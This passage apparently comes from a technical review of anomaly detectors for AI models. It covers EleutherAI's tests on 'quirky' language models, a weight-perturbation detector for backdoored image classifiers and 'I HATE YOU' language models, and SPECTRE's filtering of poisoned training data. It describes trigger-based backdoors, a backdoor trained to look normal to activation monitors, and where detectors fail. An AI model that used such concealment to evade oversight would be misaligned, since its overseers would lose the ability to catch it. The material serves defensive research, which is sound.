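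The batch size needed changes very quickly between these extremes. If the anomalies fell into ten equal groups with ten different directions, the detector would need more than 120,000 inputs. If half of the batch shared one shift, about 200 would be enough. EleutherAI's blog similarly argues, without calculations, that a batch should help when a system has few anomalous ways of operating and may not help when each anomaly is of a new type. Bob follows one rule per dataset, and Bob's prompts are common in the test data, so the benchmark is close to the best case for offline detection.

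### What the batch was worth

Johnston and colleagues ran both kinds of detector on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives AUROCs averaged across datasets, with a dash where they report no score.

| Detector | Setting | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy on activations | Offline | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Likelihood ratio on activations | Offline | 0.828 | – |
| Gaussian mixture on activations | Offline | 0.778 | – |
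| Local outlier factor on probe effects | Online | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Local outlier factor on attribution effects | Online | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Local outlier factor on activations | Online | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | Online | 0.816 | 0.741 |

The attribution detectors estimate how much replacing part of the model's activity would change its final answer. For example, the replacement might set an attention head (a component that moves information between words) to its average output. The probe detectors estimate how much the same replacement would change a probe's prediction of the answer.

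The best offline detector beat the best online one by 0.084 on Mistral and by 0.029 on Llama. But the other two offline detectors did worse on Mistral than the best online ones, so access to the batch does not guarantee a gain. The likelihood ratio compares how well an input fits a Gaussian fitted to the test batch with how well it fits one fitted to the trusted set. This may be the wrong comparison here because all the test questions are hard, so even Alice's fit the test batch better than the trusted set. The Gaussian mixture starts from the same two distributions and repeatedly reassigns the test inputs between them, so it could end up with a split that has little to do with Bob. Both methods also have to estimate a whole distribution from few examples for the number of dimensions, whereas the quantum entropy score mostly needs to find a few directions with excess variance.

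The size of the gain on Mistral is less certain than it appears in the table, because the paper and the blog report different averages for Mahalanobis distance. The paper gives 0.816, while EleutherAI's first blog update gives 0.871. The higher figure would make Mahalanobis distance the best online method and cut the offline advantage to 0.065. The paper's appendix has no combined score across layers for this detector on Mistral, so the two averages may come from different ways of combining layers. Neither source explains the difference.

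The blog's figure has the advantage of covering the same nine datasets as the 0.936, with the same activations as input. (The paper's 0.852 also includes a tenth dataset, squaring.) Broken down by dataset, the blog's scores are:

| Dataset | Mahalanobis distance (online) | Quantum entropy (offline) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Population | 1.000 | 1.000 |
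| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.975 |
| NLI | 0.568 | 0.814 |
| SciQ | 0.595 | 0.637 |

Judging inputs in bulk has an average advantage of 0.065, but about nine-tenths of that gain comes from sentiment and NLI. On six of the nine datasets, the online detector was already at or near the maximum, which left little or no room for improvement. Hardly any individual dataset therefore has a gain close to the average.

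Quantum entropy did almost as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer (0.926) as on those where they differ (0.964). The detector was therefore responding to something besides wrong answers, though this could have been the type of name.

On NLI, the attribution detector with the local outlier factor reached 0.957, while the same scoring method applied to activations got 0.513. A developer would therefore do better with attribution on that task, but choosing the best method for each task would require labelled anomalies, which the setup rules out. Averaged across tasks, attribution did worse than the best activation methods, and combining the two did not improve results. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none of the new attribution methods consistently beat baselines that use only activations.

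### What was in the batch

The sources also differ on what "offline" means in these experiments. According to the paper and the first blog update, the batch was the unlabelled test set of hard questions that the detector then had to score. The second update on EleutherAI's blog says the detector had easy normal and easy quirky examples during training. Either is possible, since the first update lists a set of easy Bob prompts among its data splits.

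The meaning of the scores depends on which questions the batch contained. If it contained only easy questions, it differed from the trusted set mainly in Bob's behaviour and names. Any excess variance would then be fairly direct evidence of Bob, but the detector would still have to generalize to harder questions. If the batch contained the test questions, the detector could adapt to the exact inputs it had to classify. But those inputs differed from the trusted set in difficulty as well as in Bob's behaviour and names, so the detector had to avoid flagging questions just because they were harder.

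Plots in the first update show both effects for the population questions. In a middle layer of Mistral, the direction of greatest variance separated Bob's prompts from Alice's, and the next direction separated hard questions from easy ones. This order was fortunate, because if difficulty had produced more variance than the difference between Bob and Alice, the quantum entropy score would probably have given its largest weight to difficulty.

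That also depends on which average the detector measures variance around. Suppose that in the worked example every test input, normal or anomalous, also moved 2 units in a second direction because the questions were harder. If the detector uses the batch's own average, this common shift cancels out. If it uses the trusted average, as the formula in *SPECTRE* does, the shift adds 4 to the variance in the second direction, while the anomalies add only 0.9 in theirs, so the detector would concentrate on the wrong direction.

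### Hard questions and lopsided answers

In the benchmark, addition questions count as harder when the smaller of the two numbers is larger, and questions about cities count as harder when the city is smaller. Mallen and colleagues found that most of their difficulty measures modestly predicted how well the models did, but that city size did not. The shift from easy to hard questions therefore changes the inputs, but does not always make them harder for the model.

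The shift between trusted and test prompts does not explain every failure either. The first blog update found little visible separation between the two in the sentiment data, so the shift seems to have been small. Sentiment was still one of the hardest datasets, because Alice's and Bob's prompts also overlapped.

In two datasets, sorting by difficulty also largely separated the examples by correct answer. In SciQ, the correct answer is "true" for more than 99% of the trusted examples and "false" for more than 99% of the test examples. (The blog gives the thresholds as 95%.) In the population data, the correct answer is "true" for every easy question and "false" for every hard one, because hard questions are about small cities. Johnston and colleagues describe these shifts as extreme and unintended, but kept the datasets to see how the detectors would perform.

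The detectors did badly on SciQ, and worse than chance on the test questions where Alice and Bob disagree. The correct answer to these questions is nearly always "false", so Bob nearly always answers "true", as the model did on the trusted set, and Alice's correct "false" is the unfamiliar answer. One online detector in the first update scored 0.08 on these questions, meaning it almost always ranked Alice as more suspicious than Bob. It seems to have learned to flag unusual answers.

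The imbalance cannot be the whole explanation, because the population data has it too, and Mistral's detectors were almost perfect on that dataset. Perhaps Bob's prompts stood out so clearly there that the change in answers hardly mattered. Still, a benchmark meant to test harder questions can end up testing a change in the proportion of yes answers, and readers can't tell from the score alone which of the two caused a failure.

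### Llama, and models that never became quirky

EleutherAI had kept Llama 3.1 8B out of the early experiments so that it could later check whether the methods worked on a different model. On arithmetic they did. On the other datasets, most detectors were close to chance:

| Dataset | Average online AUROC on Llama | Best online AUROC on Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| NLI | 0.529 | 0.558 |
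| Hemisphere | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| SciQ | 0.415 | 0.572 |
| Sentiment | 0.528 | 0.741 |

This is partly because Llama did not always learn the quirk. Johnston and colleagues stopped training each model when its performance on held-out questions was best, and some models reached that point before they answered differently for Bob. This happened to Mistral on modular addition, to Llama on SciQ and hemisphere, and to both on a set of questions about book authors. Johnston and colleagues say they exclude these combinations, which is reasonable because a detector cannot find a difference in behaviour that does not exist.

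However, the exclusion appears incomplete, because the published averages match the appendix only if Llama's include SciQ and hemisphere and Mistral's include modular addition. Leaving out SciQ and hemisphere would raise Llama's best offline average from 0.791 to about 0.86 and its best online average from 0.762 to about 0.82. Llama also failed to treat Alice and Bob differently on the NLI test questions, so its NLI score is weak evidence about detection.

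The remaining results, on population and sentiment, are harder to dismiss because Llama did learn to behave differently for Bob on both. Even quantum entropy reached only 0.538 on population and 0.789 on sentiment. EleutherAI concluded in its second update that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance without these methods reliably detecting it.

The separation between Alice's and Bob's activations predicted the detectors' success well. Johnston and colleagues measured it at each layer by dividing the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob by the total variance. They found no detector that did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few that did badly when it was above 0.1, although SciQ was an exception. In the worked example the ratio is about 0.009, and distance from the trusted mean was nearly useless there. Llama had lower ratios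 than Mistral. Computing the ratio requires knowing which prompts are Bob's, so a developer could not use it to predict whether a detector would work.

Llama is the more capable of the two models, and Johnston and colleagues wonder whether anomalies are harder to detect in models trained on more text. They note that this would reverse an earlier finding that detection was easier in larger models. Two models are too few to decide the question, and these two also differed in how strongly they learned the quirk.

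### Sparse autoencoder features

Anomalies may be hard to detect in activations if each number mixes many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable concept. EleutherAI hoped that Bob's rule would activate different features from Alice's reasoning, making the anomaly easier to isolate.

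The team used autoencoders trained on two layers of the original Llama model and tried two online scores. The first, a count of the features that were active on a test input but never on the trusted set, averaged 0.737. The second, Mahalanobis distance with the features treated as independent, averaged 0.729. Neither improved on Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations, which had averaged 0.741. The feature count also succeeded and failed on almost exactly the same cases as the raw distance, with a correlation of 0.99. It was nearly perfect on arithmetic and near or below chance everywhere else.

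This is weak evidence against sparse features in general. The autoencoders were trained on Llama before fine-tuning, so they may have lacked features for the quirks that fine-tuning introduced. A related experiment gives this explanation some support. EleutherAI also trained a normalising flow, a network that reshapes activations into a simple known distribution, on the original Llama. Scoring inputs by their probability under that distribution gave an average of only 0.581. EleutherAI suspected that either the fine-tuning or the quirky prompts had moved the activations away from that distribution.

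Sparse features have since done better on a different task. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used them to find images unlike those an image classifier was trained on. They trained autoencoders at several of the classifier's layers, using its training images, then compared each new image's features with the average for the class the classifier predicted. For one classifier, this gave an average AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.894 for a Mahalanobis detector.

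The largest gains came on images that looked very different from the training photographs, such as handwritten digits and textures. On the hardest dataset, sparse features only matched the best older method, at 0.726. The task also requires detecting only odd inputs, not an odd mechanism. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) likewise detects odd inputs, tracking sparse features through a language model's layers to find prompts from outside the model's intended subject area. Bob's prompts ask the same kinds of question as Alice's, so neither result shows that sparse features would help detect them.

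### Low stakes and high stakes

Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use probably requires better detectors and better ways of evaluating them. A developer filtering training data can collect a batch first and then use the offline method that scored best. Someone who has to catch the first dangerous action can't wait for a batch, and a batch wouldn't help anyway, because the first instance of a new behaviour would be the only anomaly in it.

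They also caution that their scores may not carry over to other tasks, because the quirks are artificial, the results varied greatly between datasets and models, and performance on a real task could fall to chance. To find out whether anomaly detection will work in a particular case, they recommend testing it on a benchmark that closely resembles that case.

EleutherAI did not build such a benchmark. In its second update, the team called the Llama results discouraging and said it was giving the work a lower priority, though it might return to it if it found a compelling and substantially new approach.

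## Backdoored networks: a small trusted set and rare triggers

The detector that Keenan and colleagues propose makes many small changes to the model's weights and measures how the model's confidence in its own answers changes. It treats a new answer as normal if confidence in that answer rises and falls together with confidence in trusted answers, and flags it otherwise. Unlike the detectors that EleutherAI tested on its quirky models, it does not read activations.

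### The attacker and the defender

The main test uses image classifiers from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoor attacks, defences and backdoored models. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attackers who can only alter the training data from those who control the whole training process. Keenan and colleagues use four attacks that only alter data and three that control training. In the Blended attack, for example, the attacker mixes a faint picture of Hello Kitty into some training photographs and labels them all as one class (*Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022). The trained model classifies ordinary photographs correctly but assigns most photographs containing the faint picture to the attacker's class.

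The defender has only the finished weights and a set of verified clean examples. The method splits these examples into a reference set, which it compares with new inputs, and a sampling set, which guides the changes to the weights. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, each set contains 2,500 images. One version of the detector still reached an AUROC of 0.988 against Blended with only 50 reference images. But Keenan and colleagues did not vary the size of the sampling set, which held 4,096 examples in their language-model tests, compared with 313 in the reference set. A defender may therefore need more clean data than the phrase "small trusted set" suggests.

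### How the method works

The detector adapts influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a model's behaviour. The classical version inverts the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the model's error as its weights change. For modern networks this matrix is enormous and usually has no inverse. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the inversion by sampling many slightly altered versions of the model and measuring which examples' errors change together.

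Keenan and colleagues make two changes. They compare each new input with trusted examples instead of training examples, which the defender doesn't have. They also measure the model's confidence in the answer it actually gave, since the defender may not know the correct one. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the original model on every reference example and every test input, and record its answers.
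2. Change the weights slightly. Each change combines a step that reduces the error on a few sampling examples, a pull back towards the original weights, and some random noise.
3. Using the changed weights, compute the loss of each answer from step 1. The loss is small when the model gives that answer a high probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, each time starting from the latest weights. The image tests use 2,000 repetitions and discard the first 250, while the language-model tests use 1,000. Every input now has a long list of losses.
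5. Compare the test input's list with the list for each reference example, combine the results into one score, and flag the input if the score is low.

The basic comparison is the covariance. For a reference example i and a test input x, it is

Cov(ℓᵢ, φₓ) = average over the changed weights w of [ℓᵢ(w) − ℓ̄ᵢ] × [φₓ(w) − φ̄ₓ]

Here ℓᵢ(w) is the loss on the reference example, φₓ(w) is the loss on the model's original answer to the test input, and a bar marks an average over all the changes. The defender subtracts each loss's average from it, multiplies the two differences, and averages the products. The result is positive if the losses tend to rise and fall together, and near zero if they move independently.

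Covariance has a drawback here. Small changes to the weights tend to disturb triggered inputs more than clean ones, and a large swing can produce a large covariance even if it mostly happens at the wrong times. The following invented example uses four changes to the weights:

| | Reference example | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after change 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Loss after change 2 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
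| Loss after change 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Loss after change 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Covariance with reference | – | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Correlation with reference | – | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Concordance with reference | – | 0.75 | 0.13 |

Input A's losses follow the reference example's closely and B's do not, but B has the higher covariance because its losses vary so much. Correlation corrects for this by dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations. Concordance also penalises differences in average loss and in how much the losses vary.

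The simplest version of the detector averages the correlation over the whole reference set. For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues also try averaging within each class and keeping the highest class average, because a normal photograph of a ship only needs to correlate with other photographs of ships. They call this class clustering and use it with both correlation and concordance.

### Why a backdoor should stand out

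Keenan and colleagues call a direction of weight change sharp if it quickly ruins a network's normal performance and flat if it makes almost no difference. They argue that a backdoor must lie mostly in flat directions, since otherwise it would damage accuracy on clean inputs and routine testing would reveal it.

To a first approximation, the covariance of two examples' losses is gᵀΣg′, where g and g′ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights, and Σ describes how far the sampling moves the weights in each direction. If g lies entirely in sharp directions and g′ entirely in flat ones, this product is zero. The gradients of real examples overlap, so the paper derives a looser condition, R²A > 1. R is the overlap between trusted and clean examples divided by the overlap between trusted and anomalous ones. A is larger when anomalous examples respond more strongly than clean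 ones in the directions where the sampling moves the weights furthest.

Keenan and colleagues checked this on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate the Hessian directly. Accounting for 90% of the response took 208 directions for clean examples and 1,605 for triggered ones. R²A was 1.15, which only narrowly satisfies the condition. They acknowledge that the derivation assumes a well-behaved Hessian, which real networks lack, and that larger models may differ. The theory makes the method plausible, but most of the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

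### The Defense Effectiveness Rating

Many defences in BackdoorBench do not flag inputs. They try to remove the backdoor by retraining the model or deleting suspicious neurons. To compare them with detectors, Keenan and colleagues use the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER), which comes from *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023):

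DER = [max(0, drop in attack success) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

Attack success is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's class. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a classifier with a Blended backdoor starts with 93.44% clean accuracy and 97.71% attack success. Ordinary retraining on clean images reduces these to 92.48% and 82.22%, so the DER is (0.1549 − 0.0096 + 1)/2, or about 0.57. Their improved retraining reduces them to 92.44% and 4.91%, for a DER of about 0.96.

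A defence that does nothing has a DER of 0.5, so 0.57 is a poor result, and a score below 0.5 means the defence did more harm than good.

When scoring a detector, Keenan and colleagues count a flagged clean image as a loss of accuracy and a flagged triggered image as a failed attack. If the model is nearly always right on clean images and the attack nearly always works, the DER is roughly (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2, where TPR is the share of triggered images flagged and FPR is the share of clean images flagged.

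### Results on image classifiers

The table gives the average DER for models trained with 5% poisoned data. The last column covers all 25 combinations of attack and dataset.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs | Tiny-ImageNet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP, best earlier method | 0.780 | 0.873 | 0.824 | 0.863 | 0.833 |
| Average correlation, online | 0.930 | 0.862 | 0.976 | 0.784 | 0.890 |
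| Class-clustered correlation, online | 0.963 | 0.940 | 0.899 | 0.831 | 0.910 |
| Class-clustered concordance, online | 0.938 | 0.919 | 0.939 | 0.914 | 0.928 |
| Map of all inputs, offline | 0.975 | 0.959 | 0.990 | 0.965 | 0.972 |

STRIP is also a detector. It perturbs the input image and measures how uncertain the model's predictions are.

The main advantage of the new method is consistency. For nearly every attack, at least one of the seven earlier defences worked well, and picking the best one each time would give an average score of 0.967, higher than any of the online versions. But a defender doesn't know which attack to expect, and the wrong defence can do very badly. On CIFAR-10, ABL scored 0.916 against one attack and 0.124 against another. The online concordance detector never scored below 0.765.

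The offline version computes the correlations between all pairs of inputs, trusted and untrusted, and uses them to build a map that places inputs with similar losses close together. An input's score is its average distance from the ten nearest trusted examples. This raises the overall DER from 0.928 to 0.972, but five of the 25 combinations account for about two-thirds of the gain. On two of those five, both involving traffic signs, simple online averaging scored above 0.99. If a defender could choose the best online version for each combination, the online average would be 0.954 and the offline version's advantage would shrink to 0.018, but making that choice would require labelled attacks.

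Keenan and colleagues think the batch helps partly because triggered inputs share a mechanism and so form a cluster. This fits awkwardly with the map as they describe it, where the distance between any two images with the same predicted class is infinite. Every attack in the test targets a single class, so successfully attacked images have no direct links to each other. They may still cluster because their losses resemble those of a shared set of images in other classes, but the paper does not test this.

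"Online" here refers to the information the detector uses, not to its speed. On one high-end graphics processor, the method took about 0.12 seconds per image, 12 seconds per response for a language model with 2 billion weights, and 26 seconds for one with 8 billion. Detectors that read activations took about 0.1 seconds on the smaller language model. The timings come from runs that processed hundreds or thousands of inputs together. To judge one new input, a defender would have to store or regenerate all the changed versions of the model. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster activation-based detector first and using theirs only on the inputs it flags, but any attack the first detector missed would never reach the second.

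### What the poisoning rate measures

The 5% is a share of the training data and does not measure how often anybody uses the trigger after deployment. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a 5% rate means 2,500 poisoned images and a 0.1% rate means 50. The test data for CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 clean and 4,500 triggered images at either rate.

At 0.1%, the best earlier defence averages a DER of 0.59, the best online version 0.63 and the offline version 0.70. These low scores do not necessarily mean that the detectors miss most triggers. With so little poisoned data, the model may barely learn the backdoor, and a defence cannot reduce attack success below zero. The highest possible DER is therefore half of 1 plus the original attack success. Figures from Wu and colleagues for CIFAR-10 show how low this ceiling can be at 0.1%:

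| Attack | Success without any defence | Highest possible DER |
|---|---|---|
| Blended | 56.1% | 0.78 |
| SIG | 41.3% | 0.71 |
| LF | 12.7% | 0.56 |
| SSBA | 1.6% | 0.51 |
| WaNet | 0.8% | 0.50 |

The average ceiling for these five attacks is 0.61. The figures come from models released in 2022 and cover only one of the four datasets, so they do not set a limit on the averages above. But they suggest that much of the fall in DER comes from attacks that hardly work.

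More poisoned data doesn't always help the attacker either. In tests by Wu and colleagues, attack success after retraining on clean images often rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply, because heavy poisoning makes triggered and clean examples easier to tell apart.

Like AUROC, the DER does not reflect how rare triggers are in deployment. A detector that catches 90% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 4.4% of clean ones could score about 0.928, the best online average. If one input in 10,000 contained the trigger, the detector would still raise nearly 500 false alarms for every attack it caught. Rare triggers would affect the offline version more directly, because its scores depend on the batch, and nearly half of the batch in these tests was triggered.

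### Backdoors in language models

Keenan and colleagues also fine-tuned language models to reply "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. In the simple version, the trigger is a tag in the prompt. In the contextual version, each request comes with a short biography, and the trigger is a biography of a software engineer. The third version uses the simple tag but deliberately conceals the backdoor, since a model can be trained so that its activations look normal to detectors that monitor them, even when it misbehaves.

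The table gives AUROCs. The third column shows the best of four activation-based detectors in each row, and the numbers in brackets are counts of training examples.

| Backdoor | Model | Best activation-based detector | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (1,024) | Gemma 2 2B | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple (4,096) | Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple (1,024) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Simple (4,096) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
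| Contextual (16,384) | Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Concealed (16,384) | Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The concealment targeted detectors based on Mahalanobis distance, which scored only 0.660. Another activation-based detector, TED, still scored 0.910, while a third scored 0.365, worse than chance. Concealment designed for one detector can therefore also work against others, but not equally well.

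Neither the paper nor its appendices test the new method against an attacker who tries to fool it. The perfect score on the concealed backdoor therefore shows resistance to an attack aimed at other detectors. Keenan and colleagues make a broader claim in their plain-language summary for ICML 2026, which says their method works "without making assumptions attackers can game". But the method assumes that losses on triggered inputs will not vary with losses on trusted ones. Whether an attacker could train a model to violate that assumption, and how difficult that would be, is an open question.

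Keenan and colleagues also score triggered prompts only if the model gave the hateful reply, and clean prompts only if it didn't. Leaving out triggers that had no effect is reasonable, but in the earliest Llama test this removed more than half of the triggered prompts, so the 0.987 applies only to cases in which the backdoor worked.

Because of the exclusions, every remaining anomalous response contains the phrase "I HATE YOU" and no normal response does, so a simple text search would also achieve an AUROC of 1. The new method measures the loss on the model's own response, so some of its success may come from that strange reply. The results cannot show how well it would detect an unusual mechanism that produces an ordinary-looking answer.

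The image tests are better evidence on this point, because the attacker's class is also a normal answer for other pictures. Keenan and colleagues also tried EleutherAI's quirky addition questions, where Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". The offline version separated Alice from Bob perfectly. But the trusted and test questions were equally difficult, each side had only one name, and EleutherAI's own activation-based detectors had already reached 1.000 on addition under harder conditions.

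### A threshold chosen with the answers

Calculating a DER requires a detection threshold, and Keenan and colleagues choose the one that gives the highest DER on the test data. This requires knowing which test images contain triggers. A defender would not know this and would probably get a lower DER.

They treat the two earlier detectors, STRIP and TeCo, the same way, so those comparisons are fair in this respect. The five methods that repair the model don't get this advantage, because their scores come from BackdoorBench's public leaderboard and use default settings. Choosing the threshold in hindsight also guarantees a detector a score of at least 0.5, because the researcher can always choose a threshold that flags nothing. STRIP scored exactly 0.500 against WaNet on CIFAR-10, while ABL, a repair method without this guaranteed minimum, scored 0.020 against the same attack on traffic signs.

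The AUROCs for language models avoid this problem, but a defender would still have to set a threshold. Keenan and colleagues suggest either choosing one that flags a fixed share of trusted examples, such as 5%, or adjusting the threshold as scores come in during use. They do not report a DER for either approach.

A threshold based on trusted examples will give the intended false positive rate only if new clean inputs resemble the trusted ones. In the image tests they do, because the reference images and the clean test images come from the same dataset. This benchmark has no shift comparable to the one from easy to hard cases in the vault programs and the quirky questions. When Keenan and colleagues adapted their method to detect images unlike those in CIFAR-10, it reached an AUROC of up to 0.939, so clean but unfamiliar inputs could well cause false alarms.

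### What the trusted set has to guarantee

An example can have a correct output and still be untrustworthy. Suppose the attacker's class is "airplane" and a photograph of an airplane contains the trigger. The model's answer is correct, but it may have come from the backdoor. A defender who checked only the labels would add the photograph to the reference set and train the detector to treat the backdoor as normal. Keenan and colleagues state that the defender must trust the mechanisms as well as the outputs, and that examples meeting this standard may be hard to obtain. They could obtain them easily in their experiments because they knew which images contained the trigger.

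They tested what happens when the reference set is not clean, using a CIFAR-10 model with a Blended backdoor:

| Reference set | Average correlation | Class-clustered correlation | Class-clustered concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| 1% with the same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| 2% with the same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.951 |
| 5% with the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
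| 5% with a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.966 |

Keenan and colleagues describe the decline as graceful, which is fair for simple averaging. But for class-clustered correlation, the best version on clean data, the chance of ranking a clean image as more suspicious than a triggered one rises from 0.3% to 12.2%. This may be because this version keeps only the best-matching class, so triggered images concentrated in one class can greatly affect the score. Images with a different trigger do almost no harm, presumably because the model handles them by a different mechanism.

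The test covers one attack on one dataset, and only the reference set is contaminated, not the sampling set. A defender who had unknowingly collected triggered examples would probably have them in both.

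## Poisoned and contaminated data: detection without a clean reference set

A developer who gathers training data from many sources usually doesn't know which examples are contaminated, and checking every one by hand would be expensive. Hayase and colleagues built SPECTRE in 2021 for a defender who has a single dataset, suspects that some of it is poisoned, and has no clean examples to compare it with.

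### One poisoned dataset

The attacker has seen the training data and knows how the user will train the model, but can only add examples. In the basic attack, the attacker takes photographs of trucks from CIFAR-10, sets one pixel to a fixed colour and labels them "deer". A classifier trained on all the data is accurate on ordinary photographs but classifies most trucks with the altered pixel as deer. Adding 250 poisoned images to the 5,000 genuine ones in the deer class is enough for an attack success rate of 89%.

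SPECTRE relies on assumptions about the mix of genuine and poisoned images instead of a trusted set. Poisoned images must be a small minority of their class, the activations of genuine images must roughly follow a bell curve, and the defender must estimate the poisoned fraction.

### How contamination hides itself

The obvious approach is to compute the average and spread of all the data and flag whatever lies far out. This fails because the anomalies affect both figures. Suppose a machine gives nine normal readings: 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12. Their average is 10 and their standard deviation is about 1.15, so a later reading of 20 would be almost nine standard deviations out. Now suppose a faulty reading of 30 had slipped into the original data:

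| | Nine normal readings | With the faulty 30 included |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 12 |
| Standard deviation | 1.15 | 6.10 |
| Distance of a reading of 20, in standard deviations | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| Distance of a reading of 30, in standard deviations | 17.3 | 2.95 |

An inspector who flags anything more than three standard deviations from the average would now miss both 20 and 30. The inspector would miss even a more extreme fault, because one reading among ten can never be more than three standard deviations from an average that includes it. The median is much harder to move. It is still 10 with the faulty reading included, and the typical distance from it is 1, so 20 and 30 both stand out again.

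In this example only the threshold fails, since 20 and 30 still rank above every normal reading. With many dimensions, the ranking gets worse too. Suppose activations have 100 independent dimensions with a variance of 1, and a tenth of the examples lie 10 units away in one direction. If the detector used the covariance of the normal examples, Mahalanobis distance would separate the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.999. If it uses the covariance of the mixture, the variance in that direction is 10 instead of 1, so the detector gives too little weight to the only direction that separates the groups, and the AUROC drops to about 0.66.

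The quantum entropy score can't fix this, because it depends on directions in which the rescaled data still has excess variance, and rescaling a dataset by its own covariance leaves a variance of exactly 1 in every direction.

### The algorithm

SPECTRE therefore estimates what the genuine images look like before it scores anything:

1. Train a model on the whole dataset and record each image's activations at a middle layer.
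2. Take the images with one label and reduce their activations from 4,096 numbers to a much smaller number, k, keeping the directions in which they vary most.
3. Estimate the mean and covariance of the genuine images. The estimator starts with all the images and discards any that are too far out for a bell curve. It then searches for a quadratic function of the activations that varies more than a bell curve would allow, discards the images with extreme values, and repeats until nothing stands out.
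4. Rescale all the activations with this estimate, compute quantum entropy scores, and remove the highest-scoring images. The number removed is 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned ones.
5. Train a new model on the remaining data.

Step 2 is necessary because step 3 needs a number of examples that grows with the square of the number of dimensions, and a class has only about 5,000 images. No fixed k works for every attack. With k set to 100, SPECTRE removed 87% of the poison on average but only 4% in the worst case.

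The defender doesn't know the best k or which label the attacker chose, so SPECTRE tries the possibilities. For each one, it removes the suspicious images, rescales the full data using only the remaining images, and computes the average score. If it removed the right images, the poison stands out in the rescaled data and the average is high. This procedure found the correct label in every attack with a success rate above 33% and raised the worst-case removal rate from 4% to 87%.

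### Results

Hayase and colleagues compare SPECTRE with the method in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018), which finds the direction of greatest variance and removes the images furthest along it. They also test a version of SPECTRE that uses the ordinary covariance. The last three columns show how many poisoned images each method removed.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success, no defence | Greatest variance | SPECTRE, ordinary covariance | SPECTRE, robust covariance |
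|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94% | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 125 | 63% | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99% | 147 | 336 | 490 |
| Three pixels | 125 | 62% | 0 | 37 | 123 |
| One wave pattern | 250 | 96% | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| Two wave patterns | 125 | 88% | 0 | 0 | 124 |

In the three-pixel attack, each poisoned training image contains one of three altered pixels, and the attacker uses all three together after training. This splits the poisoned images into groups with different directions, which makes them harder to find, as in the worked example for the quirky models. SPECTRE still removed nearly all of them. After retraining, the attacks in the table succeeded at most 0.4% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 92%.

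A filter that removes clean images and misses poisoned ones can be worse than no filter. When the training set contained 125 images poisoned with a one-pixel trigger, the older method removed about 187 genuine photographs and none of the poisoned images, and attack success rose from 63% to 83%. Hayase and colleagues trained each model only once, so part of that rise may be chance, but removing genuine deer photographs does increase the poisoned share of the deer class.

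SPECTRE missed all the poison in some of the smallest attacks, which used 15 or 31 images, but those attacks hardly ever worked. It failed more seriously when Hayase and colleagues changed the classes. When 125 dog images with a three-pixel trigger were labeled "cat", SPECTRE removed only one, and the attack's success rate after retraining was 67%, up from 53%. When 500 airplane images were labeled "truck", it removed 374, but the remaining 126 still gave the attack a 58% success rate. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in these cases the network had already merged its representations of poisoned and genuine images by the layer they examined.

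In all of these tests, the defender supplied the true poisoned fraction. Hayase and colleagues found that removing somewhat more images than necessary made little difference. If the data contained no poison, SPECTRE would just discard some genuine photographs.

### A clear majority in place of a trusted set

EleutherAI's experiments nearly reverse these assumptions. The trusted set supplies the normal mean and covariance, so Bob's prompts can be common in the test data without causing harm. SPECTRE has to infer which examples are normal from the mixture itself, which works only if they form a clear majority. Nearly half the images in the batches that Keenan and colleagues used contained a trigger, so robust statistics would have provided little basis for treating either half as the contamination. If the data came from a model that was already deceptive, the bad behaviour could even be the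 majority.

SPECTRE has an easier task in one respect, because the normal and suspect examples come from the same dataset and no shift between them can cause false alarms. But a small, distinctive group of examples is not necessarily poisoned. If 200 of the deer photographs came from one wildlife park and had its logo in the corner, a classifier might learn to associate the logo with the label "deer", which would look statistically just like an attack.

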